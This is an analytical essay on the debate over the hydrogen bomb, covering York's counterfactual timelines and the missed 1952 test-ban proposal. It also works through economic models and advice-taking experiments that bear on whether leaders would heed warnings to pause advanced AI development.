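Most of Oppenheimer's committee believed the United States could safely do without the hydrogen bomb even if the Soviet Union built one. Truman decided to pursue the bomb, so nobody found out whether they were right, but the tests both countries held over the next six years give some idea of what would have happened if the United States had held back.

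One can estimate how much harm would have followed in the critics' worst case, in which the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and builds the bomb anyway. That estimate puts a rough ceiling on the harm from waiting. It is safer than a guess about how Stalin would have answered an offer he never received, but it can't replace one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) warns that the early nuclear years are a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed how they ended. It therefore puts more weight on how officials formed their beliefs than on the outcome.

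### What waiting would have cost

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, made the best-known attempt at a worst-case argument in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, which starts from the actual tests. On November 1, 1952, the United States exploded a device called Mike, which released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), roughly 1,000 times as much as the first atomic bombs. Mike used an arrangement that Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had come up with in 1951, which let a small fission explosion ignite as much fusion fuel as the designer wanted. It weighed about 80 tons and ran on liquid deuterium, so it was an experiment and not a usable weapon. The device tested in March 1954, called Bravo, used solid fuel, yielded 15 megatons and was easy to adapt for aircraft.

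The first Soviet test involving fusion, in August 1953, yielded only a few hundred kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). It used a lot of fissionable material to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and York did not count it as a superbomb. The Soviet Union first tested a superbomb in November 1955, with a yield of a few megatons.

York's argument also depends on King, a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb that the United States tested in November 1952. Hans Bethe had originally proposed it as a substitute for the Super. King was probably more powerful than the device the Soviet Union tested the following August. So if the United States had followed its advisers, it would still have matched the largest Soviet bomb until at least late 1955.

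York then imagined two worlds in which the United States gave up the Super and the Soviet Union did not. The worlds differ only in how fast Soviet scientists work after 1953.

| Test | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| First Soviet test involving fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
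| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

York got the American dates by assuming that the Soviet test of August 1953 would have set off a crash program in the United States. The real program took a little under three years from Truman's decision to the Mike test, so at the same pace a program begun in August 1953 would have reached that point in the spring of 1956. York thought the work would probably have gone faster the second time. Theorists would have kept working before the program began, and tests of boosted fission bombs would have supplied data. Electronic computers, which were barely running when the real designers needed them, would have been in regular use.

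In the worst case, the United States gives up a three-year lead and ends up between two months ahead and five months behind. York considered a gap of that size meaningless because going from a working prototype to a large stock of weapons usually takes several years, and the United States had more production capacity. In the more probable case, the United States keeps a substantial lead.

The weakest assumption in this argument is that the Americans would have had the crucial idea on schedule. Teller and Ulam had it during the final calculations for George, a 1951 fusion experiment that the government added in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. If the United States had renounced the Super, it might not have held that test. York expected the booster work to lead to the same idea eventually, which is plausible, but no one could have predicted when, and a crash program without the idea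 could have taken much longer than the first one.

Soviet scientists needed the idea too, and York thought the Mike test had helped them find it by showing that a much better design existed, and perhaps also through clues in its fallout. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), first published in 1990, agrees that debris from Mike "may well" have given away the essential secret, which was that fusion took place under strong compression. It also reports that British scientists learned the key to the design from debris of the 1955 Soviet test. However, the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague gathered snow after the American test, hoping to analyze the fallout, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Knowing that such a bomb was possible may have mattered more. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of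 the Atomic Bomb*, describes the same effect in 1945, when Hiroshima proved that atomic bombs worked and the Soviet government immediately scaled up its own program.

The committee's majority wanted the hydrogen bomb never to be produced. Even if York is right about all the dates, in both of his scenarios the Soviet Union builds it anyway and the United States drops its restraint after about three and a half years. York shows that the advice was not reckless, but not that it would have worked. He did see "much less than an even chance" of a better outcome, in which the ideas behind the bomb came late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to negotiate limits on it. He thought the benefit would be large enough to justify a small risk.

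York also compared only the two sides' arsenals. McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that York's case was "persuasive technically, but not politically". Bundy thought any president who had renounced the weapon alone and then watched the Soviets apparently pull ahead would have suffered the heaviest political damage. That is a real drawback for the person making the decision. Bundy concluded that Truman chose correctly between the options he was given.

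### A second chance in 1952

Bundy complained that Truman had heard only two options, to renounce the weapon unilaterally or to pursue it. Truman could also have offered the Soviet Union a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Like the pledge Fermi and Rabi had proposed in 1949, the ban would have relied on detection from a distance instead of inspectors. Both sides could have continued theoretical work, but since only a test could show that a design worked, a test ban would have largely served as a ban on the weapon.

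Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi and Rabi to elaborate, and no sign that the staff working for Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal studied the idea. Oppenheimer understood it, but in the fall of 1949 he warned the diplomat George Kennan that any arms control plan less binding than the existing American one would cause too much dispute inside the government to be ready in time.

The idea came back in 1952, when the State Department appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament chaired by Oppenheimer. One member was Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the Second World War. According to the department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), on May 6 Bush suggested telling the Soviets that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised the same. He presented this as a way to find out, without inspections,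 whether they kept their word.

The officials at that meeting had just been discussing a "standstill" agreement on armaments. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, thought one was nearly impossible because the two sides would have to agree on categories of forces and on what counted as replacement or training. This was a good objection to freezing whole armies, but it was much weaker against Bush's proposal, which covered only one kind of explosion.

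In early September the panel's members were still unsure whether to submit a report at all, partly because they feared it would leak, according to a Truman Library (1952) memorandum. They later urged the government not to hold the test, which was due on November 1. A State Department comment from September, in *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952), treated major new approaches as not feasible before the end of the year. It added that the United States already had an unusually favorable position on disarmament. Because the test was eight weeks away, waiting until the end of the year amounted to refusing to call it off.

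A short delay would have done little harm to the weapons program. Bethe, who by then was helping with the bomb, wanted to postpone the test until after the presidential election. He wrote that a postponement of two weeks or a month would be "almost unnoticeable", according to *Weekly Document: Bethe Argues Against Mike Test, 1952* (2012). But a serious negotiation would have taken much longer than a month, and might have left an expensive device and its crew waiting in the Pacific indefinitely.

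Bush took his case as far as Acheson, who would not try to change the plan. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. He did hear a separate suggestion to wait until after the election, which he regarded as letting politics interfere with national security. At Oppenheimer's security hearing two years later, his accusers held it against him that he and Bush had urged a delay.

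Bundy called 1952 the last chance, since a test ban could prevent the weapon only if it came before the first test. His *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952), which enclosed the minutes of the panel's June meeting, shows that he was close to these events. He was also a friend of Oppenheimer's in later years. He claimed that nobody in the government had seriously examined the option, and the surviving American records support this. He did not claim that Stalin would have agreed or that an agreement would have lasted.

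### Whether Stalin would have agreed

The strongest reply to Bundy is that Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb did not depend on Truman's decision. According to York, both countries gave the weapon high priority at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, and both had studied it seriously for years before. Sakharov had joined a Soviet group working on it in 1948. Bundy admitted that he knew of no evidence of Soviet hesitation and that the little evidence available pointed the other way.

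Sakharov, who became a leading designer of the Soviet weapons and later a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his circle from pressing on. He thought they would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness. David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, also doubts that Stalin would have reciprocated. These judgments count heavily against the 1949 majority's hope of setting an example. They count somewhat less against a mutual test ban, because Stalin could have accepted one while his scientists kept working on the design, and because Sakharov was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's diplomacy.

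Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test. If the Americans had postponed the test for half a year, they would have been dealing with his successors. But nobody could have planned on his death, and his successors went ahead with their own test that August.

A ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have been easier to verify than the broader test bans that came later, because a 10-megaton explosion is impossible to hide. According to the National Security Archive, experts from both sides judged in 1958 that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, but only 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Because underground tests were harder to detect, they were left out of the 1963 test ban treaty. That treaty had no inspectors either, and by 1982 it had lasted almost twenty years. But it came after both countries had tested their hydrogen bombs,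 when they had much less to lose by giving up atmospheric tests.

A harder problem for a ban in 1952 was deciding which devices it would cover. American boosted bombs and the Soviet device of 1953 all burned some fusion fuel, so negotiators would have had to agree how much was too much and then judge the amount from debris. Because a test is one of the last steps in developing a bomb, a government could also have prepared in secret and broken its promise with a single explosion. According to one official American paper published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union was certain to evade any agreement to suspend tests. In a later State Department record, a working group expected American weapons laboratories to deteriorate during a suspension, at a rate that would depend on how permanent the staff thought it was.

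In the fall of 1952, however, the Americans were in a good position to take these risks, because they had a device ready to test. If they had caught the Soviets cheating, they could have exploded it soon afterwards. But having the device ready would also have made the offer look suspicious in Moscow, since a ban at that point would have kept the Soviet Union behind. The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites work that blames a similar suspicion for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet government saw that plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

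The archives mostly establish facts about the American side. They confirm the dates of the tests, the ability to detect them and the failure to study a ban, but on the Soviet side they confirm only that the program started early. York's later date for a Soviet superbomb is an informed guess, because it depends on how much the Mike test sped up the Soviet scientists. There is even less evidence for how Stalin would have responded to an offer. Zaidi and Dafoe had the same difficulty with the diplomacy of the 1940s, and concentrated on the United States because historians have written relatively little about the Soviet side. It seems fair to conclude that an American renunciation would not have stopped the Soviet program, and that a mutual test ban was unlikely to succeed but the United States would have lost little by trying for one.

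### How far the case applies to AI

York's argument applies to AI only if AI has an equivalent of the fission stockpile. York argued that the United States could safely let the Soviets go first because it already had enough fission bombs to deter them. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious plateau. A country that declined to build the next tier of AI could not be confident that its existing models would protect it from a rival that built it. This makes restraint harder, and it is probably the difference that most weakens York's argument when it is applied to AI.

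Private ownership makes restraint harder for AI too. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, so Truman could have stopped the American hydrogen bomb with one order. Private companies do most of the work on AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expected them to advance the science whatever governments did. A chief executive who follows advice to stop can bind only one company. But a company does not need a president's permission to hold back, and it has no duty to defend a country.

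In 1950 only two countries were seriously trying to build a hydrogen bomb. Restraint on AI would be harder because the barriers to entry are lower and an agreement would have to cover more developers, any of which could spoil it. Ord estimates that the wartime atomic bomb project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, nearly one in a thousand Americans, and that its spending peaked at about 0.4 percent of the country's output. Few governments could have considered a project of that size. The 2025 review also describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, whereas in York's account the United States was comfortably ahead.

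**Commercial value** is a further obstacle. Nobody could sell hydrogen bombs, so the advisers of 1949 were not asking anyone to give up revenue. AI is already a major part of the economy, and the next model may be useful in medicine or research as well as profitable, so a decision-maker could refuse to give it up for reasons other than greed. Developers could still sell their existing models during a halt on the next tier, which makes the obstacle slightly smaller.

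The comparison is more encouraging on **scarce inputs**. The most capable models need large numbers of advanced chips, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that many proposals treat these chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium, because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Uranium was harder to control than people often assume. By Ord's account, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but low-grade ore was too common for them to keep control in the long run. Chips may be easier to control, at least for a while, which would make restraint easier. But hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium because they are not radioactive. Controls on chips also do much less good once someone has copied a finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

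The hydrogen bomb was an almost ideal case for detection, because its makers had to test it and the test sent debris around the world. An AI developer can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data center and evaluate it in private, which makes restraint harder because nobody can be sure that rivals are holding back too. One of the studies in the 2025 review argues that inspectors could make the problem no worse than those nuclear arms control has handled, if they concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods ahead of time. How long such an agreement could last would depend on how quickly developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

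AI development may also **speed itself up**. A hydrogen bomb doesn't help design the next one, but companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for later models. If two developers each double their models' capability every year and one pauses for six months, it will stay six months behind, but the difference in capability between them will double every year. This makes it harder for one developer to pause alone. Self-acceleration also strengthens the case for a joint pause, since each tier would arrive sooner than the last and leave advisers less time to examine it.

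**The political setting** makes restraint harder for AI in some ways and easier in others. By 1949 people had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks of AI as subtle and dependent on theory, and the 2025 review finds no shared international view of them. But in 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe also judged that the great powers knew more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and that their interests were less completely opposed. Ord hoped in 2022 that AI would escape the arms-race dynamic because the world was not on the brink of total war. Such judgments can quickly go out of date, and Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first is closer to the 1950 reasoning for pursuing the hydrogen bomb.

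Finally, the hydrogen bomb was much more clearly separated from earlier weapons than any tier of AI capability is from the one below it. Boosted fission bombs blurred the boundary, but a 10-megaton hydrogen bomb still had twenty times the yield of the largest fission bomb. AI capabilities mostly improve gradually and unevenly, so a rule has to rely on either a measurable proxy, such as computing power, or a judgment about what a model can do. Developers can get around a limit on computing power by finding better methods, and they can dispute the judgment, so restraint is harder to agree on and enforce.

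Bush knew that he had to win his argument before November 1, 1952, the date of the test. Someone who proposes a mutual promise not to build the next tier of AI may not know which training run will reach it until the model exists, as OpenAI's Astra suggests.

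## Models and experiments on why decision-makers overrule advice

Decision-makers may overrule a panel of experts because they doubt what the experts say, or because they fully believe the experts but still think stopping would do more harm than good. More credible advisers would help in the first case but make little difference in the second, where the panel would do better to explain how restraint could work.

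### How much a biased adviser's warning is worth

Economists call advice "cheap talk" when the adviser loses nothing by giving it, so anyone can issue a warning whether or not it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker but wants a somewhat different outcome. Even when both act rationally, the adviser reveals only the broad range in which the truth lies.

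Suppose the danger of a project is a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The leader wants precautions that match the danger. The advisers know the number and want precautions 10 points stronger. If the leader took their figure at face value, the advisers would add 10 to the true number. The leader would learn to subtract 10, the advisers would add more, and before long the leader could not infer the danger from the exact figure.

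Advisers can still communicate credibly with two words, "low" for a danger below 30 and "high" for anything above it. The leader responds with precautions at the middle of each range, 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". At a danger of exactly 30, the advisers would like precautions of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so they gain nothing by choosing the wrong word. But "high" covers everything from 30 to 100, so advisers who have found a danger of 95 can't distinguish their warning from one about a danger of 35.

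The smaller the bias, the more words can keep their meaning. Three can at 5 points, and none can at 25 or more. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, an adviser who wants exactly what the leader wants can reveal everything, while one who gains whatever the leader loses can convey nothing useful.

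Advisers often give a plain yes or no, and how much a "stop" should raise a leader's estimate of the danger then depends a lot on how often they say it about safe projects. If 200 of 1,000 projects are dangerous, a leader who has heard no advice puts the chance of danger at 20 percent. A balanced panel says "stop" to 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 30 percent of the safe ones, giving 180 correct warnings and 240 false alarms. A project this panel warns against therefore has a 43 percent chance of being dangerous (180 out of 420). The table compares this panel with one that nearly always says "stop" and a panel of enthusiasts who rarely do.

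| Panel | Says "stop" to dangerous projects | Says "stop" to safe projects | Chance of danger after "stop" | Chance of danger after "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Alarmed | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| Enthusiastic | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

The alarmed panel misses the fewest dangerous projects, but its warnings barely change the leader's estimate from 20 percent. A "stop" from the enthusiasts is almost conclusive, although they miss half of the dangerous projects. Oppenheimer's committee had some of the enthusiasts' credibility because it recommended more fission bombs in the same report.

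A leader rarely knows these percentages. A panel on a new capability tier has no record of past warnings to check, so the leader has to guess how readily it would have said "stop" to something harmless. Opponents can therefore greatly weaken the advice's influence without disputing any of the evidence, just by persuading the leader that these experts would have objected to anything.

### Believing the advisers and going ahead anyway

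The leader's decision also depends on how much of the danger stopping would remove. Suppose a dangerous project would do 100 units of harm, and stopping forgoes 20 units of benefit whether or not the project is dangerous. After a warning from the balanced panel, the expected harm is 43 units, so stopping is worthwhile only if it removes more than 20 of them, or about 47 percent of the danger. After a warning from the enthusiasts, the threshold is only about 23 percent.

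If nobody else can build the technology, stopping removes all the danger, and the leader should take either panel's advice. But if a rival will probably build it anyway, and stopping at home would remove only 30 percent of the danger, then stopping after the balanced panel's warning saves about 13 units and loses 20. The leader goes ahead, despite accepting everything the panel said about the danger. The same leader would stop if the warning came from the panel of enthusiasts, because stopping would then save about 26 units.

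If stopping removes less than a fifth of the danger, it isn't worthwhile even when the danger is certain. More proof of danger then doesn't help the advisers, who instead have to increase the share of the danger that restraint removes. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge and Bush's test ban were attempts to do this, because each would also have restrained the Soviet Union.

Rivalry can also change which panel is more useful. If stopping removes all the danger, the leader gains more on average from the balanced panel, which catches nearly twice as many dangerous projects as the enthusiasts. If stopping removes only 60 percent of the danger, the leader gains more from the enthusiasts, because the losses from the balanced panel's false alarms outweigh the benefit of catching more dangerous projects. A government that expects its rivals to continue therefore has a legitimate reason to prefer advisers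 who like the technology, although they will warn it about only half of the dangers.

Both sides of a real dispute can make their case with this arithmetic by changing the numbers. Someone who thinks the project could kill everyone would put the project's harm far above 100. At 1,000, with the harm from delay still at 20, the balanced panel's warning justifies stopping even if stopping removes only 5 percent of the danger. Senator McMahon, who feared a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb, would have put the harm from delay far above 20.

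### Handing over the decision, or promising to follow advice

A leader who knows that advisers shade what they say can let them make the decision. In the example with a danger between 0 and 100, advisers with a bias of 10 would set every precaution 10 points too high. If the leader keeps the decision and the advisers report only whether the danger is "low" or "high", the precautions miss the right level by 14.5 points on average, compared with 25 points with no advice. Handing over the decision gives better results than listening at every bias below 25 points, the only range in which listening helps.

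Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found a similar result in a more general model. A leader does better to delegate to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, as long as their disagreement is small compared with the leader's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the leader worse off, unless the disagreement is extreme. This may be because a subordinate who fears a veto proposes what the leader will accept, so the leader loses some of the benefit of the subordinate's knowledge.

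Consulting advisers through an intermediary sometimes works better than either arrangement. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. It finds that for some levels of disagreement, the senior official's filtering makes it safer for the junior official to be honest, and the minister does better than by delegating.

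Dessein's result applies best when advisers know nearly everything that matters, which is roughly true of the scientists who help set American catch limits for fish. It applies less well to a new weapon or AI model, because the right decision also depends on rivals and costs that technical advisers may know little about.

A leader can also keep the decision and promise in advance to follow the advice. Such a promise may persuade a rival to hold back too, and it can protect the leader from their own judgment when money and prestige are at stake. But the leader may no longer want to keep the promise when the warning comes. Suppose a leader expects stopping to remove 60 percent of the danger. A warning at 43 percent would then make stopping worth 26, more than its cost of 20, so the leader promises to heed such a warning. By the time it arrives, a rival has caught up, and stopping would remove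 only 30 percent of the danger. Stopping is now worth 13, less than its cost, so the leader wants to break the promise even though the danger has not changed.

A promise therefore adds little to good intentions if the leader can freely withdraw it. Anthropic's old commitment to pause training was such a promise, because the company could rewrite its own policy. Making the promise harder to break does not always help, because a leader who cannot respond to a rival may accept the delay and still face most of the danger. Conditional restraint avoids some of this problem because the promise includes the conditions under which the leader may resume.

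### What happens when several teams race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity *e* ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

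When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*). If that value is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

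With μ at 1 and complete enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If there are two teams and they are only half as hostile, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. The teams in this model already know the risk, so an adviser would tell them nothing new by explaining it. The adviser could prevent the disaster by making the teams less hostile or persuading some of them to merge.

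Information about capabilities can increase the danger. For two fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. This result is awkward for advisory bodies because governments often ask them how far along the competition is. However, when enmity is low and capability matters little, making everyone's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

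The model leaves out much that matters for advice. The teams choose their level of safety only once and cannot pause or make agreements, and only the winner's precautions count. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. According to Gan's paper, the race can go on forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back. A panel that convinces both firms that the risk is high could therefore change what they do, which it could not in the older model.

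People who argue for racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that description in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing increases the risks to the country that races, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a leader who overrules advisers because of a rival may be mistaken about the country's own interest. Their last point depends on how much the rival reacts, so it would have been weak in 1949, when the Soviet Union was studying the hydrogen bomb regardless of what the Americans did.

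Some experimental evidence suggests that people's position in a race affects how cautious they are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development while competing with an opponent. They responded to the opponent's previous choices, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose Unsafe. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain this. If company executives behave the same way, advice to hold back will meet the most resistance at the companies in second or third place. But the experiment was a stylized game and did not test whether players would listen to an adviser.

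### How long a country has to answer a secret advance

Restraint could remove a larger share of the danger if rivals agreed to it and each could detect the other's cheating in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time they would have.

Suppose the leading country stops improving its AI and a follower does not. The follower closes the gap in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount each month, *a*, and copying the leader's methods closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains, *δ*. Copying slows down as the follower gets closer because there is less left to copy. If the gap at the start is *G*, the follower draws level after

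T = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. In Gan's main scenario the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, twice as long as its lag would suggest.

This also shows how much a country could achieve by pausing alone. In the scenario, a race at full speed carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, reduces that to 29 percent, provided that the first country to finish can end the danger from both programs. That is a cut of 64 percent, well above the 47 percent that the balanced panel's warning required. But if the follower carries on to the end whatever the leader achieves, the pause reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent, a cut of about 5 percent. Advisers who want a country to pause alone would need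 to justify the first assumption.

Under an agreement, both countries stop, but the follower might secretly resume. The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. This window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because they keep installing chips. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so the later the follower cheats, the faster it catches up.

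Gan then asks whether the two countries would want to keep such an agreement. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2. If one country cheats and the other catches it in time, the result is an open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent, because a 32 percent chance of 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of 3.2 average about 2.5. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32 percent, and faster inspection costs more.

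| Month of the pause | Response window | Detection rate needed, per month | Value of the agreement after paying inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race than pay for the inspectors once the value in the last column falls below 1.0. This happens in month 18.9 of the pause, when the window reaches 6.9 months.

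Gan was responding to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. The table's calculations assume a 36-month pause. A longer pause would not change the date at which the agreement stops being worthwhile, and in a variant with slower AI progress, Gan found the same date for pauses of 36 and 72 months. Extending the main scenario's equation to month 60 gives a response window of about 1.1 months. With nothing else changed, the agreement would last that long only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes and the leader could restart almost at once.

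Even in the shorter pause, the agreement lasts until month 10.9 instead of 18.9 if the leader needs two months to restart. The United States could have restarted quickly in 1952 because its device was ready to test. An advisory body that recommends conditional restraint on AI may also need to recommend keeping a program ready to resume, which will seem odd to people who want the program to end.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to at least month 31.8, and requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would extend it to month 25.5. Closer rivals have less time. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, the window is only 4.4 months on the first day, and the agreement never starts at the assumed monitoring cost.

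These dates depend heavily on values that Gan chose for illustration. The game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, half the 80 percent that the underlying scenario implies. At 80 percent, a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the danger is much lower, the countries gain so little from cooperating that, at the assumed cost, they stop paying for inspectors almost immediately.

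The 32 percent detection rate also offers limited reassurance, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. However, Gan treats even a temporary loss of the lead as decisive, although in the main scenario a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish first. It therefore seems reasonable to accept that the time to respond shrinks as long as the stock of chips grows, but not to rely on any particular month.

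### How far people move toward advice in the laboratory

In the models, people weigh advice correctly. Psychologists have tested this assumption many times with the same basic task. A participant makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the adviser's that the participant moves. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 30 percent.

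People usually give an adviser's opinion less weight than their own, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) explained as egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. They also studied how advisers acquire a reputation. Averaging the estimates of two equally well-informed people would give the advice a weight of 50 percent, but *Paying due heed to others' opinions* (Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio, 2019) puts the usual figure at about 30 percent. One likely explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but see only the adviser's conclusion.

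*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 participants. People moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested good quality. The adviser's apparent quality was the only characteristic that independently predicted how far people moved.

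Differences of this size can decide a close case. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a project is dangerous, and the advisers think it is 80 percent. If the leader gives an ordinary panel's advice a weight of 37 percent, the leader's estimate rises to 42 percent. If a better-regarded panel gets a weight of 48 percent, it rises to 49. Using the earlier figures of 100 for the harm and 20 for the loss from delay, and expecting stopping to remove 45 percent of the danger, stopping is worthwhile only if the estimate is above 44 percent. The leader would therefore stop on the advice of the better-regarded panel but not the ordinary one. If stopping removed only 30 percent of the danger, the leader would overrule both.

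The averages also don't show that many participants either keep their first estimate or adopt the advice entirely. This may make the experiments a little more like politics, where a leader usually has to approve a project or stop it.

But the tasks in these experiments are very unlike a decision about a weapon or an AI model. According to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), participants typically estimate the calories in food, the dates of historical events or the distances between cities. They lose almost nothing by taking the advice, and nobody lobbies them to ignore it. People discount advice even under these conditions, but the experiments don't measure how much more a leader would discount it when following it means giving up something valuable.

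### Experiments with officials

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials, who control real budgets. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) describes the first, in which 764 officials estimated how much a program for young children would raise test scores. The researchers then offered them the results of an evaluation. The officials were willing to pay an average of about $36 from an experimental budget to see them, and they paid more for larger studies. On average, they changed their beliefs in the direction of the findings, though about a quarter did not change them at all.

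In the second experiment, the researchers followed 1,818 municipalities whose mayors attended a convention in Brasília. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of those invited attended. The researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later and found that attending the session had increased the use of such letters by 10 percentage points; the rate in the control group was 32 percent.

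This is unusually good evidence because it measures what governments did, not only what officials said. It also suggests that some politicians fail to act on research only because nobody has told them about it. But a reminder letter is cheap, brings in money and has no powerful opponents, and Hjort and colleagues point out that the result may not hold for expensive or difficult policies. They also could not rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked just as well.

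American politicians also seem willing to learn from experts. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers across the country and showed them established findings on three policy debates, some more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. The policymakers' beliefs and preferences both moved toward the evidence, whichever party it favored. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, later found the published results almost perfectly replicable. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports a newer experiment with local officials, which also found that strong evidence can shift attitudes.

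These results count against the view that politicians reject experts whenever the message is unwelcome, but they reveal much less about whether politicians will act on unwelcome advice. Lee's respondents were answering a survey, so changing their minds committed them to nothing, and the mayors adopted a policy that would probably pay for itself. Neither study tested whether people would give up a project they wanted, under pressure from a rival, because of a harm that had not happened yet, and almost none of the research on advice does. Truman's case suggests that these conditions matter, since he could have believed every technical statement in the advisers' report and still have ordered the work to continue.

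Crisis exercises come closer to that situation than laboratory tasks do, because they can include rivals, secrecy and time pressure. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about advanced AI, players make decisions for governments and AI companies. RAND, an American research organization, has run exercises in which participants respond to an AI emergency as senior officials might. To learn whether advice to stop makes any difference, the organizers would have to run the same crisis many times, give the recommendation to only some of the groups, and make players give something up if they stop.

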